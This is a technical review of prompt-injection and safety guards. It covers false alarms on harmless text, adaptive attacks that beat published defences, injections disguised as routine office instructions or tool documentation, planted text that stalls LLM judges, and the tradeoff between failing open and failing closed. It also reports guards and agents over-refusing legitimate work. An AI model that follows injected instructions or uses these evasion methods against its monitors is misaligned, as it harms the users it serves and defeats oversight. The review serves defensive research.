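The main subject of the 2024 work was over-defence, or flagging harmless text because it superficially resembles an attack. In one example, a programmer asked whether to ignore a warning in some code, and ProtectAI v2, then one of the best open injection guards, labelled the question an injection. Its attention weights, which roughly indicate the words a model draws on, were concentrated on "ignore".

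To measure the problem, Li and Liu built NotInject, a test made up of 339 harmless sentences, so every flag is a false alarm. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts, then picked out words that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and then three people with security expertise removed words that had little to do with attacks, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around them, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. After an automatic check, people reviewed all the sentences by hand.

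| Guard, 2024 | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

ProtectAI v2's results are the clearest evidence that trigger words cause false alarms. It flagged three times as many NotInject sentences as other harmless texts, and its false positive rate rose from 24 per cent with one trigger word to 54 per cent with three. Prompt Guard's result is harder to attribute to trigger words, because it also flagged most of the other harmless texts. Li and Liu's comparison with random guessing at 50 per cent is a poor yardstick, because NotInject contains no attacks and a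 guard that never flags anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 had a nearly perfect score but missed more than 70 per cent of attacks in separate testing.

Training a classifier on more attacks can make it flag more harmless text. When the researchers added 435 injections in rarer formats, such as spreadsheets and log files, the share of attacks their classifier caught rose from 70.2 to 76.0 per cent, but its false positive rate on NotInject also rose, from 24.8 to 35.7 per cent.

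To reduce false alarms, the researchers first looked for the classifier's trigger words by feeding it every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged pointed to a shortcut. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences around combinations of the flagged tokens, and the researchers retrained the classifier from scratch with these sentences in the training data. The false positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7 to 12.7 per cent, while the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0 to 77.4 per cent. When they instead trained the existing classifier further on the new sentences, the false positive rate fell only to 31.9 per cent.

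Adding too many retraining sentences makes the classifier miss more attacks, even though Li and Liu call the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free". The classifier caught 80.6 per cent of attacks with 500 extra sentences but 71.1 per cent with 2,000, though with 2,000 it flagged only 7.4 per cent of NotInject. The test also favours the method. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the NotInject sentences and the retraining sentences from the same prompt, and the researchers chose 1,000 sentences because that number gave the best average on the test sets. On a separate set of difficult harmless texts from the security company Lakera, the false positive rate fell much less, from 12.1 to 8.9 per cent.

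The version published in 2025 renamed the model PIGuard. In the *AutoDojo* experiments, PIGuard greatly reduced the number of tasks agents completed, even with no attack present, which shows that the retraining did not fix over-defence on agent traffic.

### The same test in 2026

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran NotInject on eight more recent guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. The table gives the number of false alarms among the 113 sentences at each level.

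| Guard, 2026 | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are far better than most of those from 2024, but they are not evidence that injection detectors have improved. All eight guards look for harmful content such as violence or hate speech, so their developers had little reason to train them to treat "ignore" as suspicious. Llama Guard 3 raised one false alarm in each year, and in 2024 it caught few attacks. The 2026 test did not include injections, so the guards that raised no false alarms could still miss most injections. A guard with a perfect score on 339 sentences could also still flag up to about 0.9 per cent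 of harmless text, which is high for traffic in which attacks are rare.

PHTest is a better test of over-defence in these guards because it consists of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The two-billion-parameter Granite Guardian flagged 72 per cent of them, WildGuard 23 per cent and LLaDA-Guard 12 per cent. The largest ShieldGemma flagged only 2 per cent, but it was also one of the weakest guards at recognising harmful text on the other benchmarks. Guards of this type also rely on shortcuts, in their case words like "kill".

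Lek and colleagues blame the usual training objective, in which the model learns to output a single verdict and can rely on whichever fragment best predicts it. LLaDA-Guard instead hides some of the text's words and estimates how well it can restore them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. Whichever assumption makes the words easier to restore becomes the verdict. Since every word can count, one alarming phrase should have less influence. The same model did worse on all five datasets when it gave its verdict directly, but it had been trained for reconstruction, so the comparison may understate what direct training could achieve.

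### Leaving out a whole dataset

Shortcuts can involve more than single words. If all the emails in a training collection are harmless and all the role-play prompts are jailbreaks, a classifier can do well by recognising emails and role-play. An ordinary test will not expose this. Developers normally set aside a random part of each dataset for testing, so the test emails come from the same source as the training emails.

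Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much such tests overstate a classifier's performance. He assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47 per cent of them malicious, and merged two closely related datasets for testing. Of the resulting 17, six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless texts. He then trained a classifier on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

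His classifiers are probes, which are simple models that take a language model's internal activations as input instead of the text itself. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the usual test gave an AUROC of 0.996, and leaving out whole datasets gave 0.912. With three other models the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. The loss in accuracy varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out |
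|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Business emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row matters most for an agent with access to a mailbox. Since all the Enron emails are harmless, the fall in accuracy means that the false positive rate rose from 0.8 to 17.4 per cent when Enron was left out of training. The classifier probably learned to treat looking like an email as a sign of an attack, because most of the emails left in training were attacks. Of the two remaining email collections, LLMail contains only attacks and BIPIA is 95 per cent attacks.

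Results for unfamiliar attacks varied widely. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9 per cent of the InjecAgent attacks without having trained on them, while a probe on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. A good result with one model is therefore a poor predictor of the result with another, even for the same type of attack.

#### How many features are shortcuts

To look for shortcuts inside the probes, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A probe gives each feature a weight. He compared a feature's weight w in the full probe with its weight w₋ᵢ when dataset i was missing from training, and defined its retention as

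r = minimum over i of (w₋ᵢ / w)

A retention near 1 means the feature's weight changes little whichever dataset is left out. A retention near 0 means the weight depends on one particular dataset, and a negative value means the feature has switched from indicating attacks to indicating harmless text, or the reverse. He counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. These made up 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28 per cent) on Llama 3.1 8B, and 44 per cent on Gemma 3 27B. The cut-off is arbitrary, and moving it to 0.3 or 0.7 changes the Llama figure to 14 per cent or 56 per cent.

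Six of the 14 features would have passed a simple check, because they were active at least one and a half times as often on attacks as on harmless texts. One of these lost 97 per cent of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out, but a developer who looks only for features that separate attacks from harmless text would keep it.

Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the drop in performance. When he removed all 14 features, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

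The least successful remedy removed the 16 directions in the model's activations that best revealed which dataset a text came from. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. This suggests the problem is hard because the features that identify a dataset overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing the dataset features also removes some of the evidence of an attack. For example, an instruction inside a tool result is typical of InjecAgent, but it is also a real reason for suspicion.

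### Attacks in emails and tool messages

Fomin, who works at the agent-security company Zenity, also ran existing guards on the collection. The judge in this comparison was Llama 3.1 8B with a short prompt and no examples. "Indirect injections" are instructions planted in material such as emails, tables and code.

| Share flagged | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama 3.1 8B as judge | Probe, dataset left out |
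|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% |
| Attacks in tool messages | not tested | not tested | 21.5% | 99.2% |
| Harmless texts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The three existing guards caught only 7 to 37 per cent of the indirect injections. Llama Guard did best on harmful requests, which Meta trained it to detect. The probe caught more but also produced more false positives. A stricter threshold cut its false positive rate to 3.7 per cent, and it still caught 53 per cent of indirect injections.

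The judge's 7 per cent comes from one prompt on a small model. In a separate test with four prompts, the same model caught between 11 and 93 per cent of indirect injections, depending on the prompt. The prompt that reached 93 per cent told the model to act as a security analyst, but with that prompt the model also flagged 91 per cent of the harmless emails in BIPIA. With a more usable prompt, which included three worked examples, the model caught 46 per cent of injections and flagged 3.5 per cent of harmless texts.

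Two entries are missing because Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard have no input format for an agent's tool messages. Prompt Guard 2 takes plain text, and Llama Guard takes alternating user and assistant messages. An agent's record also contains tool definitions and tool results, which come from neither the user nor the assistant. Fomin therefore regards the gap as a design problem that more training data alone would not fix.

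A developer can still paste a tool result into either guard as if a user had written it, but the guard then has no information about where the text came from. Fomin did convert whole conversations into plain text with speaker labels for two other detectors, ProtectAI v2 and Deepset. ProtectAI v2 caught 8 per cent of indirect injections and flagged 4.2 per cent of harmless texts. Deepset caught almost every injection but flagged 82.4 per cent of harmless texts.

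### How retrieved documents change a verdict

Agents often look up documents and add them to the user's question before they answer. If a guard checks the combined text, the documents can change its verdict even if the question stays the same. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6,795 harmful questions and passages from Wikipedia. The guards were three versions of Llama Guard and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, that were prompted to act as judges. Each guard checked every question once alone and once with five passages.

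On average, the verdict changed for 10.9 per cent of the questions, and 72 per cent of those changes were from correct to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with changed verdicts for 24 per cent of the questions. About nine in ten of its changes were new misses, which added roughly 19 percentage points to its miss rate. The researchers also had the guards check 54,179 answers from eight language models, with and without the passages, and 8.4 per cent of the verdicts changed although the answers were identical. In a sample of 150 changes that the researchers labelled by hand, 64 per cent were for the worse.

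Length does not seem to be the main cause, since one passage changed nearly as many verdicts as ten. On 1,569 harmless questions, many of them chosen because they sound harmful, the guards also changed about 14 per cent of their verdicts, but two thirds of these changes corrected a false alarm. She and colleagues suggest that encyclopaedic text pushes guards towards "safe" because they associate it with harmless content. This would be another shortcut, which reduces false alarms but makes guards miss more harmful text.

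Nearby text can also cause false alarms. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe answers with both safe and unsafe prompts. Qwen3Guard was supposed to judge only the answers, but the share it flagged was 42 percentage points higher after unsafe prompts. ShieldGemma, which has a separate input template for judging answers, showed no increase.

Simple fixes helped only a little in tests by She and colleagues. More reasoning reduced the share of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts that changed by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. Telling the guards to disregard the documents made verdicts on questions more stable for three of the five guards, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

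A developer who wants to catch harmful requests can avoid much of the problem by checking the user's message before adding any documents. This does not work for prompt injection, because the hostile text is in the documents. The experiments used harmless passages and guards built to detect harmful content, so they do not show how often an injection detector would miss an injection in a long, otherwise harmless document.

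### What a false alarm costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the harness does with the flagged item. If it removes a flagged email, the agent continues without it and may give the user an incomplete answer with no sign that anything is missing. If it aborts the run, the task fails. If it asks the user, it takes up time that the agent was meant to save. A request to summarise 20 harmless emails would trigger three or four false alarms at the 17.4 per cent false positive rate of the probe that had not trained on the Enron emails.

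Over-defence is harder to work around on tool results than on user messages. Users can rephrase their own messages, and those who do so regularly will learn which words to avoid, but neither they nor the agent can rephrase a customer's email. Retrying often doesn't help either, because a classifier normally gives the same text the same score. An agent that fetches a blocked email again will use another model call and hit the same block.

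A guard with a low average false positive rate can still be close to useless for people such as programmers and security analysts, because false alarms cluster in their work. Some of them will switch it off, and it then catches nothing for them. Suppose one guard catches 90 per cent of attacks, but a third of its users disable it because of false alarms. Another catches 75 per cent, and everybody keeps it on. If attacks are spread evenly over the users, the first guard stops 60 per cent of attacks and the second stops 75 per cent. The first does even worse if the users who disable it receive more attacks than the rest.

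## What happens when attackers adapt to the classifier

A guard that catches 75 per cent of attacks maintains that rate only while attackers keep sending the same texts. An attacker whose injection fails can reword it and try again, but most of the miss rates reported so far come from tests in which nobody reworded failed attacks.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, researchers run a guard once on each attack in a collection and count how many pass. This estimates how often the guard misses similar attacks. But an attacker needs only one text that passes, and can use the guard's responses to earlier attempts to find it. In an adaptive test, a person or a program gets a goal, such as making the agent send a certain email, and revises the attack after each verdict until it works or the budget runs out. The attack success rate is the share of goals reached within the budget.

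The more attempts an attacker makes, the more likely it is that at least one gets through. Feedback raises the chance further, because the attacker can build on the wordings that came closest. An adaptive success rate of 90 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 90 per cent of injections get through, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of adaptive attacks on guards so far, and its team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They point out that even an adaptive test cannot prove a defence robust, since a better attacker may succeed where the tester failed. An attack program may also learn to fool the scoring software instead of the defence. This happened in one of their experiments, so they checked all the attacks by hand.

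### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

| Defence | Method | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
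| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Separate detector | 90% or more |
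| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the outside text makes a model lose a secret | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares the agent's tool calls in two runs | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, and the other defences in the table target injections. The tests used different benchmarks and kinds of attack, so the table does not rank the defences.

The study assumed a strong attacker because it aimed to find out whether each defence could be broken, however much computing that took. It also followed cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. To attack the four detectors, the study used a program in which a language model wrote and revised injections, with up to 800 queries per task. After each query, the program received information on what the agent had done, whether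 the detector had flagged the text and how confident the detector was.

In tests of MELON, knowledge of the design helped attackers, but most attacks succeeded without it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. A tool call that appears in both runs probably comes from the outside text, so MELON flags it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the attack program succeeded in 76 per cent of cases when it had no information about this check and in 95 per cent when it had the full design.

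#### The four detectors

Three of the detectors are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google service. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 pairs of user task and attacker's goal from AgentDojo, leaving out the banking environment because they considered it less realistic. The fixed attack was the benchmark's standard message. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the results were:

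| Detector | User tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard shows the difference between fixed and adaptive tests most clearly. It stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive program still reached 71 per cent of its goals. Prompt Guard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the fixed attack, so their adaptive results show less about the effect of adaptation.

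The agent's own model also affects these figures, because an attack succeeds only if the injection gets past the detector and the model then follows it. With no detector, GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack but followed adaptive ones in 75 per cent of cases. Adding PIGuard lowered the rate to 49 per cent and Model Armor lowered it to 56 per cent, while Prompt Guard left it at 75. With Protect AI it was 81 per cent, but this figure excludes some goals that became impossible because the detector mistook the secret the attacker wanted for an attack and removed it.

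The study does not report false positive rates for the detectors. The nearest measure is the share of user tasks that the agent completed with no attack present. PIGuard and Protect AI each reduced this from 72 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks to 38. The false positive rate per item could be much lower than this drop suggests, because an agent reads many items during a task and one false alarm may be enough to make the task fail. Nasr and colleagues write that all the detectors substantially reduced the agent's usefulness, but with Prompt Guard, Gemini completed only two fewer tasks and GPT-5 Mini completed more.

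PIGuard's advantage under adaptive attack therefore came with a very large loss of legitimate tasks. Raising its threshold to recover some of them would probably also let more attacks through. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the remaining protection would hold at a false positive rate low enough for practical use.

#### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Entrants wrote text that the agent would read in a tool result, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and could then try again. The organisers did not tell them which models they were attacking or whether a defence was present.

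Together, the human entrants defeated every challenge, including the 29 combinations of task, defence and model that the program also attempted. The program succeeded on 69 per cent of those 29. Three entrants tried all 29; the best succeeded on 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program. Much of the human advantage therefore came from many people trying each challenge, while the program had one run of up to 800 queries.

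Detailed contest results cover only two of the four detectors, each on one pair of tasks. With Prompt Guard, between 1.0 and 23.8 per cent of submissions succeeded, depending on the agent's model. With Protect AI, the success rate ranged from 32.5 per cent on one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to a rate that rounds to zero on GPT-5. These rates were often higher than those in the matching challenge without a detector. This is poor evidence that detectors help attackers, because entrants decided how often to submit and could reuse what had worked in the other challenge. The rates also combine results from beginners and experts.

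### Injections that read like work

Many of the successful injections contained no obvious sign of an attack. They presented the attacker's action as a routine part of the job, such as a step that office policy required. Companies write real instructions like these, and employees want their agents to follow some of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a detector reading the text out of context cannot flag these injections without also flagging many more harmless texts.

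For example, a supplier's email might ask the online shop's agent to copy all invoices to a new accounts address. The wording could be the same whether the request is genuine or an attempted theft. Ray's argument about information implies that more training cannot help a guard tell the two apart if it reads only the email.

Attackers can hide harmful instructions even more easily in tool descriptions, because these are meant to tell the agent what to do. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 32 test cases in which a tool's description presents a harmful action as one of the tool's requirements. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the attacks succeeded in 99.7 per cent of runs without a guard and 84.4 per cent with filters based on Llama Guard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in 98.0 per cent of runs without the filters and 99.8 per cent with them. The agent usually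 completed the user's task as well, so the user had little reason to suspect an attack.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the guard's prompt interfered with Gemini's own refusals, but the rise is about three of 160 runs and could easily be chance. The experiment also used fixed attacks, and Llama Guard looks for harmful content, so the results do not show how a specialised injection detector would perform. They do show that an attack that reads like documentation can get past a content filter without adapting to it.

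Nasr and colleagues doubt that retraining a detector on the attacks that beat it is enough, because image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks soon failed against new ones. Image classifiers became robust only when training kept generating new attacks against the current version, and then only against the kinds of attack it generated. For text detectors, training on injections that read like office work also makes them more likely to flag real office work. Li and Liu found a milder form of this tradeoff when adding injections to InjecGuard's training data increased its false alarms.

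### What the mathematics proves

#### Gaps in a region of harmful text

An experiment finds particular attacks that pass, while a proof can cover a whole region of possible inputs. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for such a proof in the last step of a classifier. By that point, the classifier has turned the text into a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, and it computes the score

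σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b)

where the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. They drew boxes around the positions of known harmful texts, so that each coordinate xᵢ in a box lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ.

Since σ always rises with its input, the lowest score in a box occurs at one corner. To find that corner, take the lower limit of each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper limit of each coordinate with a negative weight. The lowest input to σ is then

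z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. Otherwise the box contains a gap, which is a position among the harmful texts that the classifier would let through.

The researchers trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and used 10,000 harmful texts to define the boxes. Every arrangement of boxes had a gap, for all three classifiers and at both thresholds they tried. This included the Llama classifier, which had caught all 100 harmful texts in an ordinary test.

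But a gap in a box may not correspond to any text. Suppose two coordinates have weights 2 and −1, the constant is zero, and the harmful examples lie at (1, 0) and (3, 2). Their scores are 0.88 and 0.98, so a threshold of 0.6 flags both. The box around them also includes the corner (1, 2), where the score is only 0.5. The method reports a gap there, although no example is near it. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit the data more closely, which reduces the empty space but doesn't remove it.

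The paper's answer to this objection is that some of the original harmful texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. So the classifier does miss real harmful texts, but this also makes the proof less informative. If the classifier misses even one example, a single box around all the examples must have a gap, and anybody could find that miss by running the classifier on the examples.

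The probabilistic version is more useful because it estimates how much of the harmful region the classifier covers. It models the harmful texts as one or more bell-shaped distributions and calculates the share of them that lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, coverage was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its coverage to 100 per cent, but the accuracy and precision at the two thresholds in the ordinary test imply that false alarms rose from 6 to 59 of 100 harmless texts. The coverage figures also depend on how well the distributions fit the real texts, and the fit may be poor.

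The analysis covers toxicity, not injection, and checks only the final step of classifiers that the researchers trained themselves. Nobody can turn a gap back into text, so the result does not show that an attacker could write a prompt that falls into one.

#### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Goldwasser and co-authors make a more general argument in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). They prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no efficient prompt filter can tell from harmless ones.

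The proof relies on the model having more computing power than its filter. An attacker can lock a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computation to solve. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the faster filter does not, so it can't distinguish the prompt from one that hides a harmless request. The proof also relies on the cryptographic assumption that such puzzles exist and have no shortcut.

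The theorem establishes that some models have this weakness, but not that any deployed agent is one of them, or how often a filter would fail on ordinary traffic. The puzzle argument does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, so it matters more for small, fast classifiers than for a large LLM judge. An agent also has to reveal part of a hidden request when it acts on it. If the request is to send a payment, the proposed tool call still contains the amount and the account, which a guard can check. Ball and co-authors also show that filtering a model's output is intractable in some settings, so checking later does not solve every case.

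Most of the meaning of the injections that got past the four detectors was easy to read, and the attacks didn't need puzzles to work. The detectors lacked the context to judge what they read. Even a filter with unlimited computing power would lack the context to judge the supplier's email.

### How much help the attacker needs

The attacker in the adaptive tests had more help than many real attackers get. Someone who emails a shop's agent doesn't normally receive the detector's confidence score and may get no reply at all. Hundreds of similar emails might attract attention, and the shop could block a sender after a few flagged messages. An attacker who can make only one attempt has a much harder task.

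Attackers can easily avoid some of these obstacles, though. Anyone can download the three small detectors and practice against them without sending any emails. The attacker must still guess which model the agent uses and what it will be doing, and Nasr and colleagues did not measure how well practiced attacks work on a different system. The contest entrants defeated every challenge without confidence scores. The program also usually stopped making progress well before it reached its limit. With GPT-5 Mini and a detector, the median successful search took between 45 and 82 queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

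Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated attacks, but their own results only partly support this. PIGuard completely stopped the fixed attack on Gemini and Protect AI halved its success rate, but Prompt Guard and Model Armor made little difference. A developer who wants protection from copied attacks should therefore test a detector against them before relying on it.

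The value of a detector depends on who attacks and how much damage they do. Suppose 95 of 100 attacks are copied texts, of which the detector stops 80 per cent, and the other five are adaptive, of which it stops 10 per cent. The detector then stops about 76 of the 100 attacks, but if each adaptive attack does ten times as much damage as a copied one, it prevents only 56 per cent of the total damage. For an agent that controls payments, the few determined attackers may matter more than all the others.

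### Making a guard reject harmless requests

An attacker can also benefit from false alarms. If a guard blocks enough legitimate work, the service becomes useless or its users switch the guard off.

The clearest measurements come from guards that check images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made small changes to harmless photographs so that four image guards would classify them as unsafe. In their scenario, an attacker posts these pictures online and other people use them in ordinary requests. The attacker doesn't know those requests in advance, so the researchers tested the pictures with requests they had not used when making the changes. Under the larger of two limits on the changes, the guards rejected between 75.6 and 85.9 per cent of requests, compared with almost none for the original pictures.

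Attackers could also choose which violation the classifier reported. When the researchers aimed for violent crime, Llama Guard 3 Vision gave harmless pictures that label in about 80 per cent of cases. A user could then be accused of wrongdoing as well as refused. Compressing or blurring the pictures before the check helped only modestly. In one test, it reduced the attack's success rate from 78.4 per cent to between 61.4 and 71.2 per cent.

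Shi and colleagues had full access to each guard's weights, and images made to fool one guard fooled another less than 4 per cent of the time. A service with a private guard is therefore much safer from this method than one that uses a public model unchanged. The experiment is also weak evidence about text guards, because attackers can't alter a sentence as finely as the pixels of a photograph.

A text guard has a simpler weakness if the harness stops the whole run after an alarm, as it did with the 2024 classifier tested on AgentDojo. An outsider who plants an obvious injection in a document that many agents read can halt all their tasks. The guard detects the injection correctly, but the harness causes the damage by stopping the run. Removing only the flagged passage would limit that damage.

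### Judges that reach no verdict

An LLM judge can fail by taking too long to answer. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the judge prolong its analysis by planting text in content that agents read. The attack works because developers prompt or train the judge to examine risks methodically, and the planted text gives it more to examine.

The attack texts made the judge write 13 to 63 times as much reasoning as harmless text of the same length, in tests on three benchmarks with eight models as judges. The researchers developed the texts on one open model, but the texts also worked on the other seven, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In a test on one of the judges, six earlier methods for slowing down language models lengthened the reasoning by at most 20 per cent, probably because they relied on unrelated problems that the judge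 did not need to solve.

The delay can spread to agents that never read the planted text. When four agents shared one judge, a single check took more than 12 minutes, and the other agents waited about two minutes. In a coding agent that rated the risk of its own actions, the planted text caused delay and also made the agent rate some harmless actions as risky.

Screening the text with a lightweight classifier first did not help. ProtectAI's injection detector gave the planted texts a probability below 0.001 of being attacks, since they contain no instruction to the agent. Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable judges are more vulnerable because they follow the planted structure more faithfully. Their results are mixed. In the web test, the delay grew by a factor of 27.6 with GPT-4o mini but only 6.9 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

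Guards that give short answers resist this attack better. One judge in the study had been fine-tuned to write a brief analysis and a verdict, and the researchers could lengthen its output only by also forcing it to continue past its normal stopping point. A small classifier that returns a score has no written reasoning to prolong. It needs less compute under attack, but it misses more of the cases that need context.

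### Allow or block when the guard fails

A time limit stops a judge from running indefinitely, but if the judge runs out of time, the harness has to handle an action without a verdict. It can let the action proceed (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Zhou and colleagues compared the two on ten shopping tasks in a simulated web shop, with a 30-second limit per check.

| Condition | Tasks completed, of 10 | Checks that timed out |
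|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 | 5 |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 | 17 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 | 34 |

When the harness allowed actions after a timeout, the agent completed a purchase with 10 of 11 steps unreviewed, including the submission of payment details. When it blocked them, 34 of 55 actions failed. Ten tasks are too few to tell how much either policy changes the completion rate, but the purchase shows that failing open can let a payment through without review.

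Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whichever policy the developer chooses, which is true if the attacker only wants to cause trouble. But a thief gains nothing from a blocked payment and may gain a lot from an unreviewed one, so the two failures are far from equal for the shop.

Failing open, which means allowing a call when the guard gives no verdict, is dangerous if an attacker can cause timeouts, because the attacker can cause them on the calls they most want the agent to make. If a guard times out on one harmless call in 1,000 only because a server is busy, allowing those calls does almost no harm and spares users some annoyance. But those past timeouts don't predict how dangerous the next one will be once an attacker can cause them.

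What the harness should do when the judge fails therefore depends on the action. The shop's harness could let the agent look up an order but hold a refund until an employee approves it. An attacker could still waste employees' time by triggering these holds, and employees who receive too many requests may approve them without reading them. The developer can reduce both problems by keeping outside text away from the judge, as AlignmentCheck does. But the judge then has less information for its verdict, and the agent may still repeat some of the planted text in its own steps.

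## Combining cheap and expensive classifiers

An LLM judge that reads the whole context is expensive to run on every item, and a small classifier makes too many mistakes to be used alone, so some developers combine the two. The benefit depends on how they combine the verdicts and how often both detectors make the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of two detectors

Suppose two detectors each catch 90 per cent of attacks and flag 5 per cent of harmless items, and their errors are independent, so an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely.

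If the guardrail blocks an item only when both detectors flag it, it catches 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of attacks and flags 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of harmless items. If one flag is enough, an attack gets through only when both detectors miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of the time. Recall rises to 99 per cent, but a harmless item now has to pass two checks, so the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 per cent. For the agent service that handles 100,000 tool results a day, 10 of them with an injection, the daily totals would be:

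| Rule | Injections caught, of 10 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Block if both flag | 8.1 | 250 | 3.1% |
| Block if either flags | 9.9 | 9,749 | 0.1% |

When attacks are this rare, requiring both flags seems like a good trade-off. It misses about one more injection a day but removes 95 per cent of the false alarms.

Most of that benefit depends on the independence assumption. If the detectors keep the same individual error rates but their errors are not independent, requiring both to flag an item still gives a recall between 80 and 90 per cent, but the false positive rate can be anywhere from 0 to 5 per cent. For example, if the second detector flags 40 per cent of the harmless items that the first one flagged, the combined false positive rate is 2 per cent, eight times the rate for independent errors.

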